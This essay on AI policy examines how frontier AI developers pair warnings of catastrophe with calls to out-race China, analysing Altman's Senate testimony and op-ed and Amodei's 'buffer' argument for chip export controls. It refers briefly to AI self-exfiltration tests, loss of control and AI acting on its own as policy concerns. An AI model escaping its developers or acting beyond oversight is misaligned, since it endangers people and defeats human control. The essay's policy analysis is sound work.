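# How frontier AI developers combine warnings of catastrophe with calls to beat China

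## The two messages and how to tell which one drives a request

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down. In the same essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

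Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several of these companies have told governments that the technology they are building could kill a great many people or permanently escape human control. Some of those same companies have also told governments that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in building it. A person can believe both messages, but they support different policies. The first is a reason to slow down and talk to Beijing, while the second is a reason to move faster and limit China's supply of chips.

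The shared-threat message is that advanced AI endangers all of humanity, whoever builds it. The rivalry message is that the main danger is China, or authoritarian states in general, leading in AI. Both often appear in the same document before a request for a particular law or rule, and it takes some work to tell which message the request depends on.

### Which companies voice which message

The purest example of the shared-threat message is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agree that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a nonprofit, released it on 30 May 2023 and described the signatories in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) as a "historic coalition". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by then, as Roose (2023) reported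 in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are also on the list. The sentence names no country and makes no request, so a signatory could support almost any policy without contradicting it.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index of AI companies gives a wider record of how openly each company and its leaders speak of extreme risk. The institute is not neutral, since it has gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. But most of the index's entries are quotations with an outlet and a year, so anyone can check them. These entries are not about China, so evidence for the rivalry message has to come from elsewhere.

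Anthropic voices both messages. According to the index, the company and its leaders speak of extreme risks regularly and without prompting, and four of those leaders signed the 2023 statement. Anthropic also wrote, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment".

OpenAI also gives both messages, though the mix has changed over time. In 2023 Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us", but in 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". In November 2025 the company itself still called the risks "potentially catastrophic". Its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a national strategy published in July 2025, mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

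The softer tone did not last. In September 2026, a few days after Altman and other OpenAI leaders warned that AI was entering an uncontrollable phase, three Anthropic researchers issued their own public warnings, one of them while resigning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10%.

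The index lists Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI on the shared-threat side only because of what individuals have said or signed. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg signed the statement and talk about the danger in interviews. But Sundar Pichai, who runs DeepMind's parent company, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. xAI publishes nothing on extreme risk, though Musk told US senators in 2023 that there was an above-zero chance of AI killing us all.

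Meta comes closest to giving only the rivalry message. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the 2023 statement, noted that Meta was missing from the list of signatories. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called talk of existential risk "complete B.S.", and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, worries more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", such as an adversarial government. Meta has also funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements warning Americans that they were in an AI race with China.

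Chinese developers have obvious reasons not to voice the rivalry message in this form. Alibaba's cloud division also rarely discusses extreme risk, so it is the clearest example of a company that voices neither message. Z.ai is harder to classify because it doesn't discuss extreme risk in its corporate communications, but its chief executive signed the call for a ban on superintelligence.

### Different threats, different things to protect

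Both messages use what scholars of international relations call securitization. A speaker securitizes an issue by presenting it as an existential threat to something the audience values, which justifies measures that ordinary politics would not allow. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) divides this into a speaker, a threat, an object to protect, exceptional measures, and an audience that accepts or rejects them. Guo and Zhang (2026) explain in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the theory treats security as a status speakers win for an issue by persuasion. An exaggerated danger may gain that status easily while a real one may never gain it, so the term does not imply anything about whether the danger is real.

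The 2023 statement presents AI as a threat to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this "macrosecuritization", meaning securitization on a planetary scale. They contrast it with *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which presents rivals such as China as a threat to the "free world". Anthropic's sentence about democracies follows this second pattern, in which AI is the prize or the weapon and the enemy is whoever else might get it. The first pattern naturally leads to rules that bind everyone who builds AI, including the speaker, while the second leads to rules that bind China.

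The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose abstracts are collected in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, doubted that the two messages could coexist in one government's policy. He compared the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI from 2014 on. Sears argued that when great powers see the matter as one of national security, their fear of "the Other" outweighs their fear of the common danger, and they put their own power first. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 post, goes further and argues that talk of a race helps bring about the dangerous world it claims only to describe. Three cases are weak support for a general law, and Sears died two months before the extinction statement came out, when the AI case had barely begun. Still, his theory is a reason to look at the measures states adopt when both fears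 are present.

### The race idea and the chip controls

The rivalry message is older than ChatGPT. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defense and technology circles immediately noticed. That same year, Altman warned American intelligence officials that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way, and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people in every area.) One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch, according to New Yorker reporting retold by Transformer. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

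The National Security Commission on AI gave the idea official standing. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, advised the president and Congress. In 2021 it warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared for China's progress, and it recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

Export controls work because frontier models need very large numbers of specialized chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries build the machines that make them. Firms need a license from the US Commerce Department to ship chips above a set performance level to China, and similar rules cover the machines. The Biden administration introduced the broad version of these controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared,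 and tightened them a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for Chinese customers that fell just under the limits. By January 2026, the Trump administration was easing the controls so that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

Smugglers get chips past the controls through third countries, and a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a data center abroad without importing anything. Clark (2025), testifying to a House committee for Anthropic, said that the whole policy would depend on closing such loopholes. A year later, Feith (2026) was still citing new reports of smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee.

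The message that America must beat China does not by itself determine what a company will ask for, because people who agree with it disagree about export controls on chips. Anthropic wants stronger controls to deny adversaries the computing power that frontier models require, according to its written answers published by the US Congress (2025). Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, sided with Nvidia, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

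Whether there is a race at all is also disputed. Transformer, in an article that argues against the idea, points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and aims to spread AI through the economy. This is good evidence of Beijing's stated goals but weaker evidence about Chinese companies, because several of their chief executives say they are pursuing AGI, though with a fraction of the funding of their American rivals.

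### Four questions to put to a request

General warnings say little about what a company will press for once a bill is on the table. A request is more revealing. Four questions bring out what is in it:

1. What does the company ask government to do?
2. Which threat does it give as the reason?
3. Does the request bind the company itself, or someone else?
4. What would it cost the company?

Readers can find the request and the stated reason in the company's text. Working out whom the request binds and what the company would give up takes some knowledge of the business. Those two answers deserve more weight, because anyone can issue a warning without giving anything up.

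Suppose a developer in California asks Congress to make an outside laboratory test every large model before release. The company's stated reason is the shared threat: a model might help a terrorist build a virus, or might evade the people running it. The rule would bind the company as well as its American competitors. If each test takes six weeks, the company loses six weeks of sales on every model and risks a model failing, so its request would cost it money.

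How much the company pays to comply depends on how the rule is drafted. If it already runs the required tests, the rule costs it little but costs a competitor that doesn't much more. If the size threshold is set just above the company's own models, it pays nothing. Axios reports that critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of inviting regulation that would favor the firms already on top.

Suppose the same company asks for a ban on selling advanced chips to a rival country, because the rival's army would use them. The stated reason is rivalry. The ban binds chipmakers and their foreign customers. The developer sells no chips, so it gives up no sales, and it may well benefit because its foreign competitors slow down and chips that would have gone abroad stay on the home market. A chipmaker would lose sales, so Nvidia has a financial interest when it argues for open trade. The ban can still be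 right, but the developer's request for it is poor evidence of how frightened the company is, since the company gives up nothing by asking.

Suppose the company then rewrites its letter to say that the ban would give democracies a lead long enough to slow down safely, which is roughly Amodei's own argument. The company now cites the shared threat as its reason, but the ban binds the same people as before and still requires no sacrifice from the company. That would change if the company promised, for example, to hold back its next model for six months once the ban took effect. Without such a promise, the gain in safety depends on what the company later chooses to do with the lead.

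Counting mentions of China is a poor substitute for asking these questions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts on AI and security and found 696 references to China in a report by the National Security Commission, which they date to 2019. Militarization made up 10.67% of the coded passages in that report, against 1.60% in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The figures describe the two documents well, but one would expect a national security commission to write about adversaries, and the count does not show what it would have given up to hold them off. OpenAI's 30-odd mentions of China are even harder to interpret, because the company cited China even as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. If that is how Washington works, speakers will mention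 China whether or not it is their main worry.

The question about the stated threat also sometimes has two correct answers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule that makes AI companies guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against Chinese theft. Even if rivalry is the only motive, the rule also keeps the models from terrorists, and it binds the companies and costs them money. They note that the United States gave up its biological weapons program partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and that the world became safer for everyone. They also describe how rivalry can increase the danger, with each state spending more on the race and taking less care because the other is doing the same.

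## Sam Altman's testimony and op-ed, 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the US Senate in May 2023 and asked for an agency with the power to stop companies, including his own, from releasing a dangerous model. In July 2024, he published an op-ed in the Washington Post on who will control the future of AI, and most of it was about authoritarian governments. When he testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he said that European-style government approval of AI would be "disastrous".

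### May 2023: a license for the most powerful models

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, quoted him as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied at length about jobs and never mentioned extinction during the hearing. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement with his name on it.

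*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that another witness had to bring Altman back to the subject. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, told the senators that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

He was more specific about nearer-term harms. He called models' ability to manipulate and persuade people one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. He expected GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to entirely automate some jobs. He also worried about models that could help people create new biological agents.

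Loss of control came up mainly in his proposals. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman named three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and it could take the license away.
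2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts would audit whether models met the standards.

In other answers, Altman explained whom the license would cover. He said the easiest threshold would be the computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as change people's beliefs or help make a novel pathogen. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need licensing, but that he wanted it for systems approaching AGI. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, while startups and open-source developers should have room to work.

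Altman asked for more regulation than IBM did. IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them".

When Senator Josh Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Altman said that audits and safety standards mattered and that pausing for a set period was the wrong approach. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so the pause would apparently have had little effect on his company. The license he proposed would also have had little immediate effect, since he meant it for later models.

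He was also wary of the rules closest to becoming law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Reuters report from later that month in which Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if its AI regulations were too burdensome. He soon said the company had no plans to leave. The episode suggests that he favored regulation aimed at future systems and had doubts about other kinds from the start.

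### What he said about China, in 2023 and earlier

The senators brought up the race more often than Altman did. Senator Cory Booker dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race", and Blumenthal warned that adversaries were moving ahead.

Altman said in his opening remarks that powerful AI had to reflect democratic values, and that American leadership was therefore critical. When Senator Peter Welch later asked what could go wrong with a new agency, the first danger Altman named was that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Altman was therefore already citing rivalry with China in his testimony as a reason not to regulate too heavily.

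Durbin asked how a US agency could deal with AI built abroad. Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as proof that countries had managed something similar before. He said the United States had so much power over the chip supply chain that it could set standards other countries would need to join. When Senator Lindsey Graham insisted that any scheme had to deal with China, Altman agreed that some controls needed to apply globally but said a world organization might not be necessary.

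Altman may have invoked China much more forcefully in private years earlier, in a 2017 pitch to US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Transformer's retelling of the New Yorker's account includes no reply from Altman or OpenAI. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch, but this is weak evidence of what Altman believed, since a sales pitch can draw on a sincere fear. However, the AI plan that China published in 2017 was an industrial plan, very different from a secret crash program.

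If the account is right, Altman was making the rivalry argument six years before he asked for a license, so he cannot have adopted it in 2025 to please a new administration. But intelligence officials would be expected to care about China, so the account also fits the suspicion that he chooses his arguments to suit his listeners.

### July 2024: the op-ed

By the summer of 2024, Altman's emphasis had changed. He opened his op-ed with a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits around the world and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He ruled out any third option. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world and China's goal of leading in AI by 2030, and warned that authoritarian leaders would use AI to spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons.

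He then made four proposals:

1. **Security.** American AI companies should protect their data centers, training data and model weights from hackers. The threat behind this is rivalry, because theft would let other countries catch up. Better security would also make it harder for terrorists or criminals to get hold of a dangerous model.
2. **Infrastructure.** Government should work with companies to build many more data centers and power plants. Here too the main reason is rivalry, with new jobs as a further benefit.
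3. **Commercial diplomacy.** Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules as other countries build AI systems. It should also decide which chips, data and code can go into data centers abroad. Altman wanted to draw more countries into an American-led coalition, so this again rests on rivalry.
4. **International norms.** The world should find new ways to set norms for developing and deploying AI, with a focus on safety and a role for poorer countries. This would require engaging with China and keeping up a dialogue. Of the four, it is the only one that rests mainly on the shared threat.

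Altman offered several models for the last proposal. One was still an agency like the IAEA. Another was to link the AI safety institutes that Britain, Japan and other countries were setting up, and to add an investment fund for computing power, open only to countries committed to democratic rules for AI. A third was ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. The US government helped create ICANN, which later became independent.

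The fund would presumably exclude China, which fits poorly with the call for dialogue. Altman did not suggest what the two governments might agree on or what the United States would offer in return. He also did not mention the licensing agency, his most concrete request in 2023. That doesn't prove he had given up on it, since the op-ed was short and about foreign policy, though it did cover data centers and power plants.

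### May 2025: infrastructure and a light touch

The second hearing, on 8 May 2025, was before a different committee, Senate Commerce, and had a different purpose. The Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, began by saying that America had to beat China and asked whether the country would choose entrepreneurial freedom or Europe's "command and control policies". *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record, also shows him complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported testing and guidance from government. Altman said in his opening remarks that Cruz had inspired him to depart from his script, and told a story about growing up with the internet in St. Louis.

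In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" and that "we need a lot more of it." He described Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI data centers in the United States, and a program to help other countries build their own data centers in exchange for investing in Stargate.

His stated reason was that an American-led, democratic version of AI had to prevail over "an authoritarian one". He did not name China, although OpenAI had named it repeatedly in its comments on the AI Action Plan two months earlier. He wrote that AGI would create "new risk areas" and that this was why OpenAI "red-teams" its models, meaning that it has people attack them to find weaknesses. He did not mention loss of control in the statement.

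His spoken requests were more specific. He asked for permits for data centers and power, more American production of chips and other equipment, visas for highly skilled researchers, and legal clarity. He told Cruz that things could "fall apart" if American rules on training data were less competitive than those elsewhere. Asked who was winning, he said that American models were the best in the world but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time".

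Altman's argument about chips had also changed. In 2023 he had hoped that American control of the supply chain would bring other countries under common standards. Now he told Senator Andy Kim that he wanted the whole world to use American chips and services like ChatGPT, because this would give the United States influence. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by then, and Altman admitted to another senator that he was "talking my book a little bit" when he stressed how important it was for America to win with products.

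On regulation, his answers varied with the question:

- Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe and create a "heavy handed" system of prior approval. Altman called that "disastrous".
- Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards. Altman said he did not think so, though it could be helpful. The other three witnesses, from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, all said yes.
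- Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether guardrails should depend on the level of risk. Altman said that made a lot of sense to him.
- Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no.
- Senator John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary testing by independent evaluators. Altman said that outside testers had helped OpenAI find many problems.

Cruz's question was loaded, and Schatz said afterwards that nobody on his side wanted European-style approval. Even so, Altman's answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier testimony. A license that a company needs before releasing a model is a form of prior approval. In 2023 Welch compared it to the license for a nuclear reactor, and Altman called that "a great analogy".

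Senator Tim Sheehy joked about Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, then asked what the companies needed to win. Altman did not discuss the danger of AI turning on humanity in his opening remarks or in his answers to the first ten senators who questioned him. The danger he volunteered was that people were coming to rely on AI for emotional support, which he raised after Senator Bernie Moreno asked about protecting children.

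### The four questions applied

| | Testimony, May 2023 | Op-ed, July 2024 | Testimony, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does Altman ask for?** | A licensing agency, tests before release, independent audits | Better security, more infrastructure, clear export rules, international norms | Faster building, competitive rules on training data, skilled immigration, light regulation |
| **Which threat is the reason?** | Mainly the shared threat | Rivalry, except for international norms | Rivalry, along with economic benefits |
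| **Whom would it bind?** | OpenAI and the other leading developers | AI companies on security; exporters and foreign buyers on chips | Hardly anyone, since most of it removes obstacles |
| **What would it cost OpenAI?** | Possibly a great deal, but only for future models | Spending on security | Very little, and it stands to gain |

The last two rows show the change most clearly. In 2023 Altman was asking the government to limit OpenAI. By 2025 he was mostly asking it to help OpenAI build and not to interfere. A license might also have protected OpenAI from new competitors, as Marcus hinted when he warned that only big companies might survive heavy rules. But accepting an agency that could close down OpenAI's business was still a real risk.

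### A changed view or a changed audience?

Altman's own explanation, which he gave to Schatz, was that some policy was good, but that "as I have learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of it going too far. He didn't say what he had learned, but his testimony contains one likely example. He told Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI often had to leave the European Union out of product launches because models had to go through a long process there, and that this was painful for users. After two years of dealing with that, a chief executive could honestly come to trust regulators less.

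Altman's answer about NIST also suggests a real change of mind. He was more reluctant than the occasion required, since executives from three other companies readily told the same senators that the country needed standards. Altman was the most reluctant of the four.

Still, the 2025 hearing was a very different occasion. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential", and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw "a notable shift in posture" in some of the industry's leaders, including Altman. In 2023 he had faced senators of both parties who regretted not regulating social media, and Graham, a Republican, had pressed hardest for a licensing agency. Two years later the chairman regarded even guidance documents as a threat to innovation. At each hearing, Altman's main message was close to what the chairman wanted to hear.

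The timing weakens this explanation. Altman published his op-ed while Joe Biden was still president, and OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, the following month, so Donald Trump's return to office cannot have caused either. But Biden's administration was also concerned about China. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to the subject, so the op-ed suited that audience too.

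A change of audience and a change of mind best explain different parts of Altman's shift. He had already raised concerns about China in 2023 and, by the New Yorker's account, in 2017. He later gave them more space, which the change of audience explains well. But he had also described the license in detail and answered questions about it from several senators, and in 2025 he rejected the principle behind it. If he was sincere both times, he changed his mind. In 2026, under the same president, OpenAI proposed limiting how fast AI advances, which also suggests that Altman responds to more than which party is in power.

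Yet Altman's explanation leaves out how much sooner he now expected AGI. In 2023 he wanted the license for systems approaching AGI, which he thought might take a long time to arrive. In his 2025 statement, he was "confident" that AGI would come during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029, so by his own forecast the systems he had wanted to license were less than four years away. Someone who has lost faith in regulators might still oppose a license, but would need another way to stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests. The outside testing that Altman endorsed in his answer to Hickenlooper was voluntary and left the decision to release with the company.

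## Dario Amodei's essays and the argument that a democratic lead buys time for safety

Altman mostly gave the two messages on separate occasions, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic has tried to combine them into a single argument. He reasons that if democracies are far enough ahead of China, they can slow down at the most dangerous stage and make their AI safe, whereas if the two sides are level, neither will dare to slow down. By this reasoning, someone who fears losing control of AI should want export controls on chips, because they widen the lead.

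Amodei developed this argument in stages between October 2024 and January 2026. At first he argued for a democratic lead without saying that it would buy time for safety.

### From the "entente" to the buffer

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for health, science and poverty. In the section on peace and governance, he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy. He worried that it would improve propaganda and surveillance, "both major tools in the autocrat's toolkit". He proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a think tank.

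Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that supported it (the "carrot"). Over time, the worst adversaries would be isolated and better off giving up the competition. Amodei called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He mentioned China mainly as a country that had failed to liberalize as it grew richer. He wanted the lead to protect democracies from conquest and prevent human rights abuses in autocracies, and did not connect it to making AI safe.

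On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration, the Wall Street Journal ran an op-ed that Amodei wrote with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, warned that another nation, "most likely China", could overtake the United States economically and militarily. They had several requests:

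- Washington should crack down on Chinese shell companies that open data centers in countries where advanced American chips are still on sale.
- Data centers in such countries should get American chips only if they meet verifiable security standards and promise not to help China's AI efforts.
- The government should track exports of AI hardware and keep the largest data centers in the United States and its closest partners.
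- It should assess the national security threats of AI systems, including how they might be used against Americans.

The last request is the closest the op-ed comes to catastrophic risk. Amodei and Pottinger did not mention loss of control.

Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Some people concluded that the export controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that they now mattered even more. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least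 for a while, and the United States and its allies might then make their lead permanent, since AI can help build better AI. He also wanted to ban sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which were still legal. This essay also doesn't mention loss of control.

Amodei made this argument in an interview with *ChinaTalk* on 5 February 2025 (Schneider 2025). Schneider pointed out that people worried about AI safety, including Amodei, had warned for years about the dangers of racing, and asked how he had come to his view on export controls. Amodei said that he had long wanted the United States to stay ahead but was talking about it for the first time. He said that if the United States were "two years ahead", it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making sure its own systems were safe, and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, the United States would have to worry both that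 China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

Later that month Anthropic issued a statement on the AI summit in Paris, which it called a "missed opportunity". It put democracies' lead in AI first, the technology's security risks second and job disruption third. On the first issue, it asked for more attention to the chip supply chain. On the second, it mentioned loss of control and asked governments to require companies to be open about their safety plans. It also asked governments to help measure dangers such as AI acting on its own. This second set of requests would bind Anthropic itself. Anthropic both warned of danger and called for a democratic lead, but it did not present the lead as a way to reduce the danger.

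Amodei set out the argument in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He named five kinds of risk: AI systems that turn on humanity, people who use AI to cause mass destruction, the seizure of power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change. Among those who might seize power, he worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democratic governments, then undemocratic states with large data centers, and then AI companies. He called a ban on selling chips, chipmaking tools and data centers to the party "perhaps the most important single action we can take". He argued that denying these things to autocracies could slow them down for a few years, giving democracies a "buffer" to "spend" on building AI more carefully, "while still proceeding fast enough to comfortably beat the autocracies".

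### The five premises

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Powerful AI is near.
2. It will give whoever leads decisive military and economic power.
3. An authoritarian lead would be worse than a democratic one.
4. Chip controls can preserve the democratic lead.
5. Democracies can spend part of that lead on safety.

The first four are enough to justify export controls, and Amodei relied only on them in the op-ed and the DeepSeek essay. The fifth is needed to argue that the controls also protect against losing control of AI. A reader can therefore agree with Amodei that chip exports should be restricted and still doubt that the restrictions make AI any safer.

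**Powerful AI is near.** In the Paris statement, Anthropic said powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. A year later, Amodei thought it could be one or two years away and was very likely within a few, though he accepted that progress might slow. By then, AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who oppose racing, also write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AGI may be well on its way.

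The timing of powerful AI matters because the chip lead will not last. Amodei told Schneider that China would probably catch up in chipmaking in 10 to 15 years, so if powerful AI took 20, there might be no lead left to use for safety work. In a footnote to his 2026 essay, Amodei said he would refuse to sell China the chips even if powerful AI took that long, because China will build its own industry anyway and sales would only help it in the meantime. That is a fair defense of export controls, but it doesn't support the argument that a lead would provide time for safety work.

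*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view that the leader in AI gains decisive power the "dominance doctrine" and cites Amodei's essays as examples. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, doubts that even superintelligent AI could easily disarm a nuclear power, because the weaker side could take countermeasures. If he is right, coming second would be bad but survivable. Amodei isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would hold. He argues that AI might find a country's nuclear submarines, or that a country might be taken over through surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment at which to threaten a nuclear response.

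Nobody can test this argument yet. But a more decisive lead would give the side that is behind more reason to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think policymakers may not take superintelligence seriously enough to go to war over it now, though that could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the entente strategy "against US national security interests".

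Amodei argues that an authoritarian lead in AI would be worse than a democratic one, and his case is strong on the risks of repression and conquest. China already uses AI for surveillance, including of the Uyghurs, and its citizens can't vote out their government. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. Amodei shares this concern and wants to rule out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda altogether.

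The premise is much weaker when the danger is loss of control, because an AI system that has escaped its developers is no safer for having been built in California. It then matters which developers would be more careful. Amodei told Schneider that DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" at withholding information about biological weapons, though he did not think that current models were dangerous in this way. But developers outside China can be careless too. In his 2026 essay, Amodei accused some unnamed AI companies of "disturbing negligence" over the sexualization of children and doubted that they would deal with the risk of AI acting on its own.

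**Chip controls preserve the lead.** The controls seem to hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder called them his company's biggest constraint, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a reply to a critic of the policy. Feith told senators in June 2026 that China's best AI chips were falling further behind American ones, largely because of the controls. Some disagree, and one critic wrote in a Fulcrum opinion piece that blanket controls did not preserve America's advantage.

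Still, a lead in chips differs from a lead in models. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models that were seven to ten months older. If the United States had spent six months of that lead on safety, it would have had one to four months left. The two-year lead in his example was a goal, and he told Schneider that a larger one was not feasible.

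Amodei thought the lead could grow because powerful AI would need millions of chips, and DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000. He also argued that a buyer could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

A thief could get around efforts to preserve a democratic lead by stealing a finished model. Amodei said keeping the most powerful models from foreign governments for two years would be "quite challenging", and that a stolen model would not be difficult to run. He thought using it to develop the next one would be much harder, so a theft might not erase the whole lead. Any plan to use a two-year lead depends on security that, by his account, companies did not yet have.

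### Whether China is racing at all

Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and argues that the story of China being locked in a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's AI+ Initiative is consistent with this view because it does not mention AGI.

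Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive has said that AGI is now the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*, calls AGI "central to Chinese President Xi Jinping's AI strategy". That claim is hard to reconcile with China's published strategy, although a government could be pursuing AGI without announcing it. Most likely, several Chinese companies want to build AGI while the state's public priority is using AI in the economy.

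Amodei's argument requires only that Chinese developers would carry on if democracies stopped. A company that wants AGI and is a year behind might well do that, even if China isn't racing. But whether China is racing affects how much time there is. If the Chinese government mostly wants to put AI to use in the economy, democracies could slow down for longer at less risk, and the case for hurrying is weaker.

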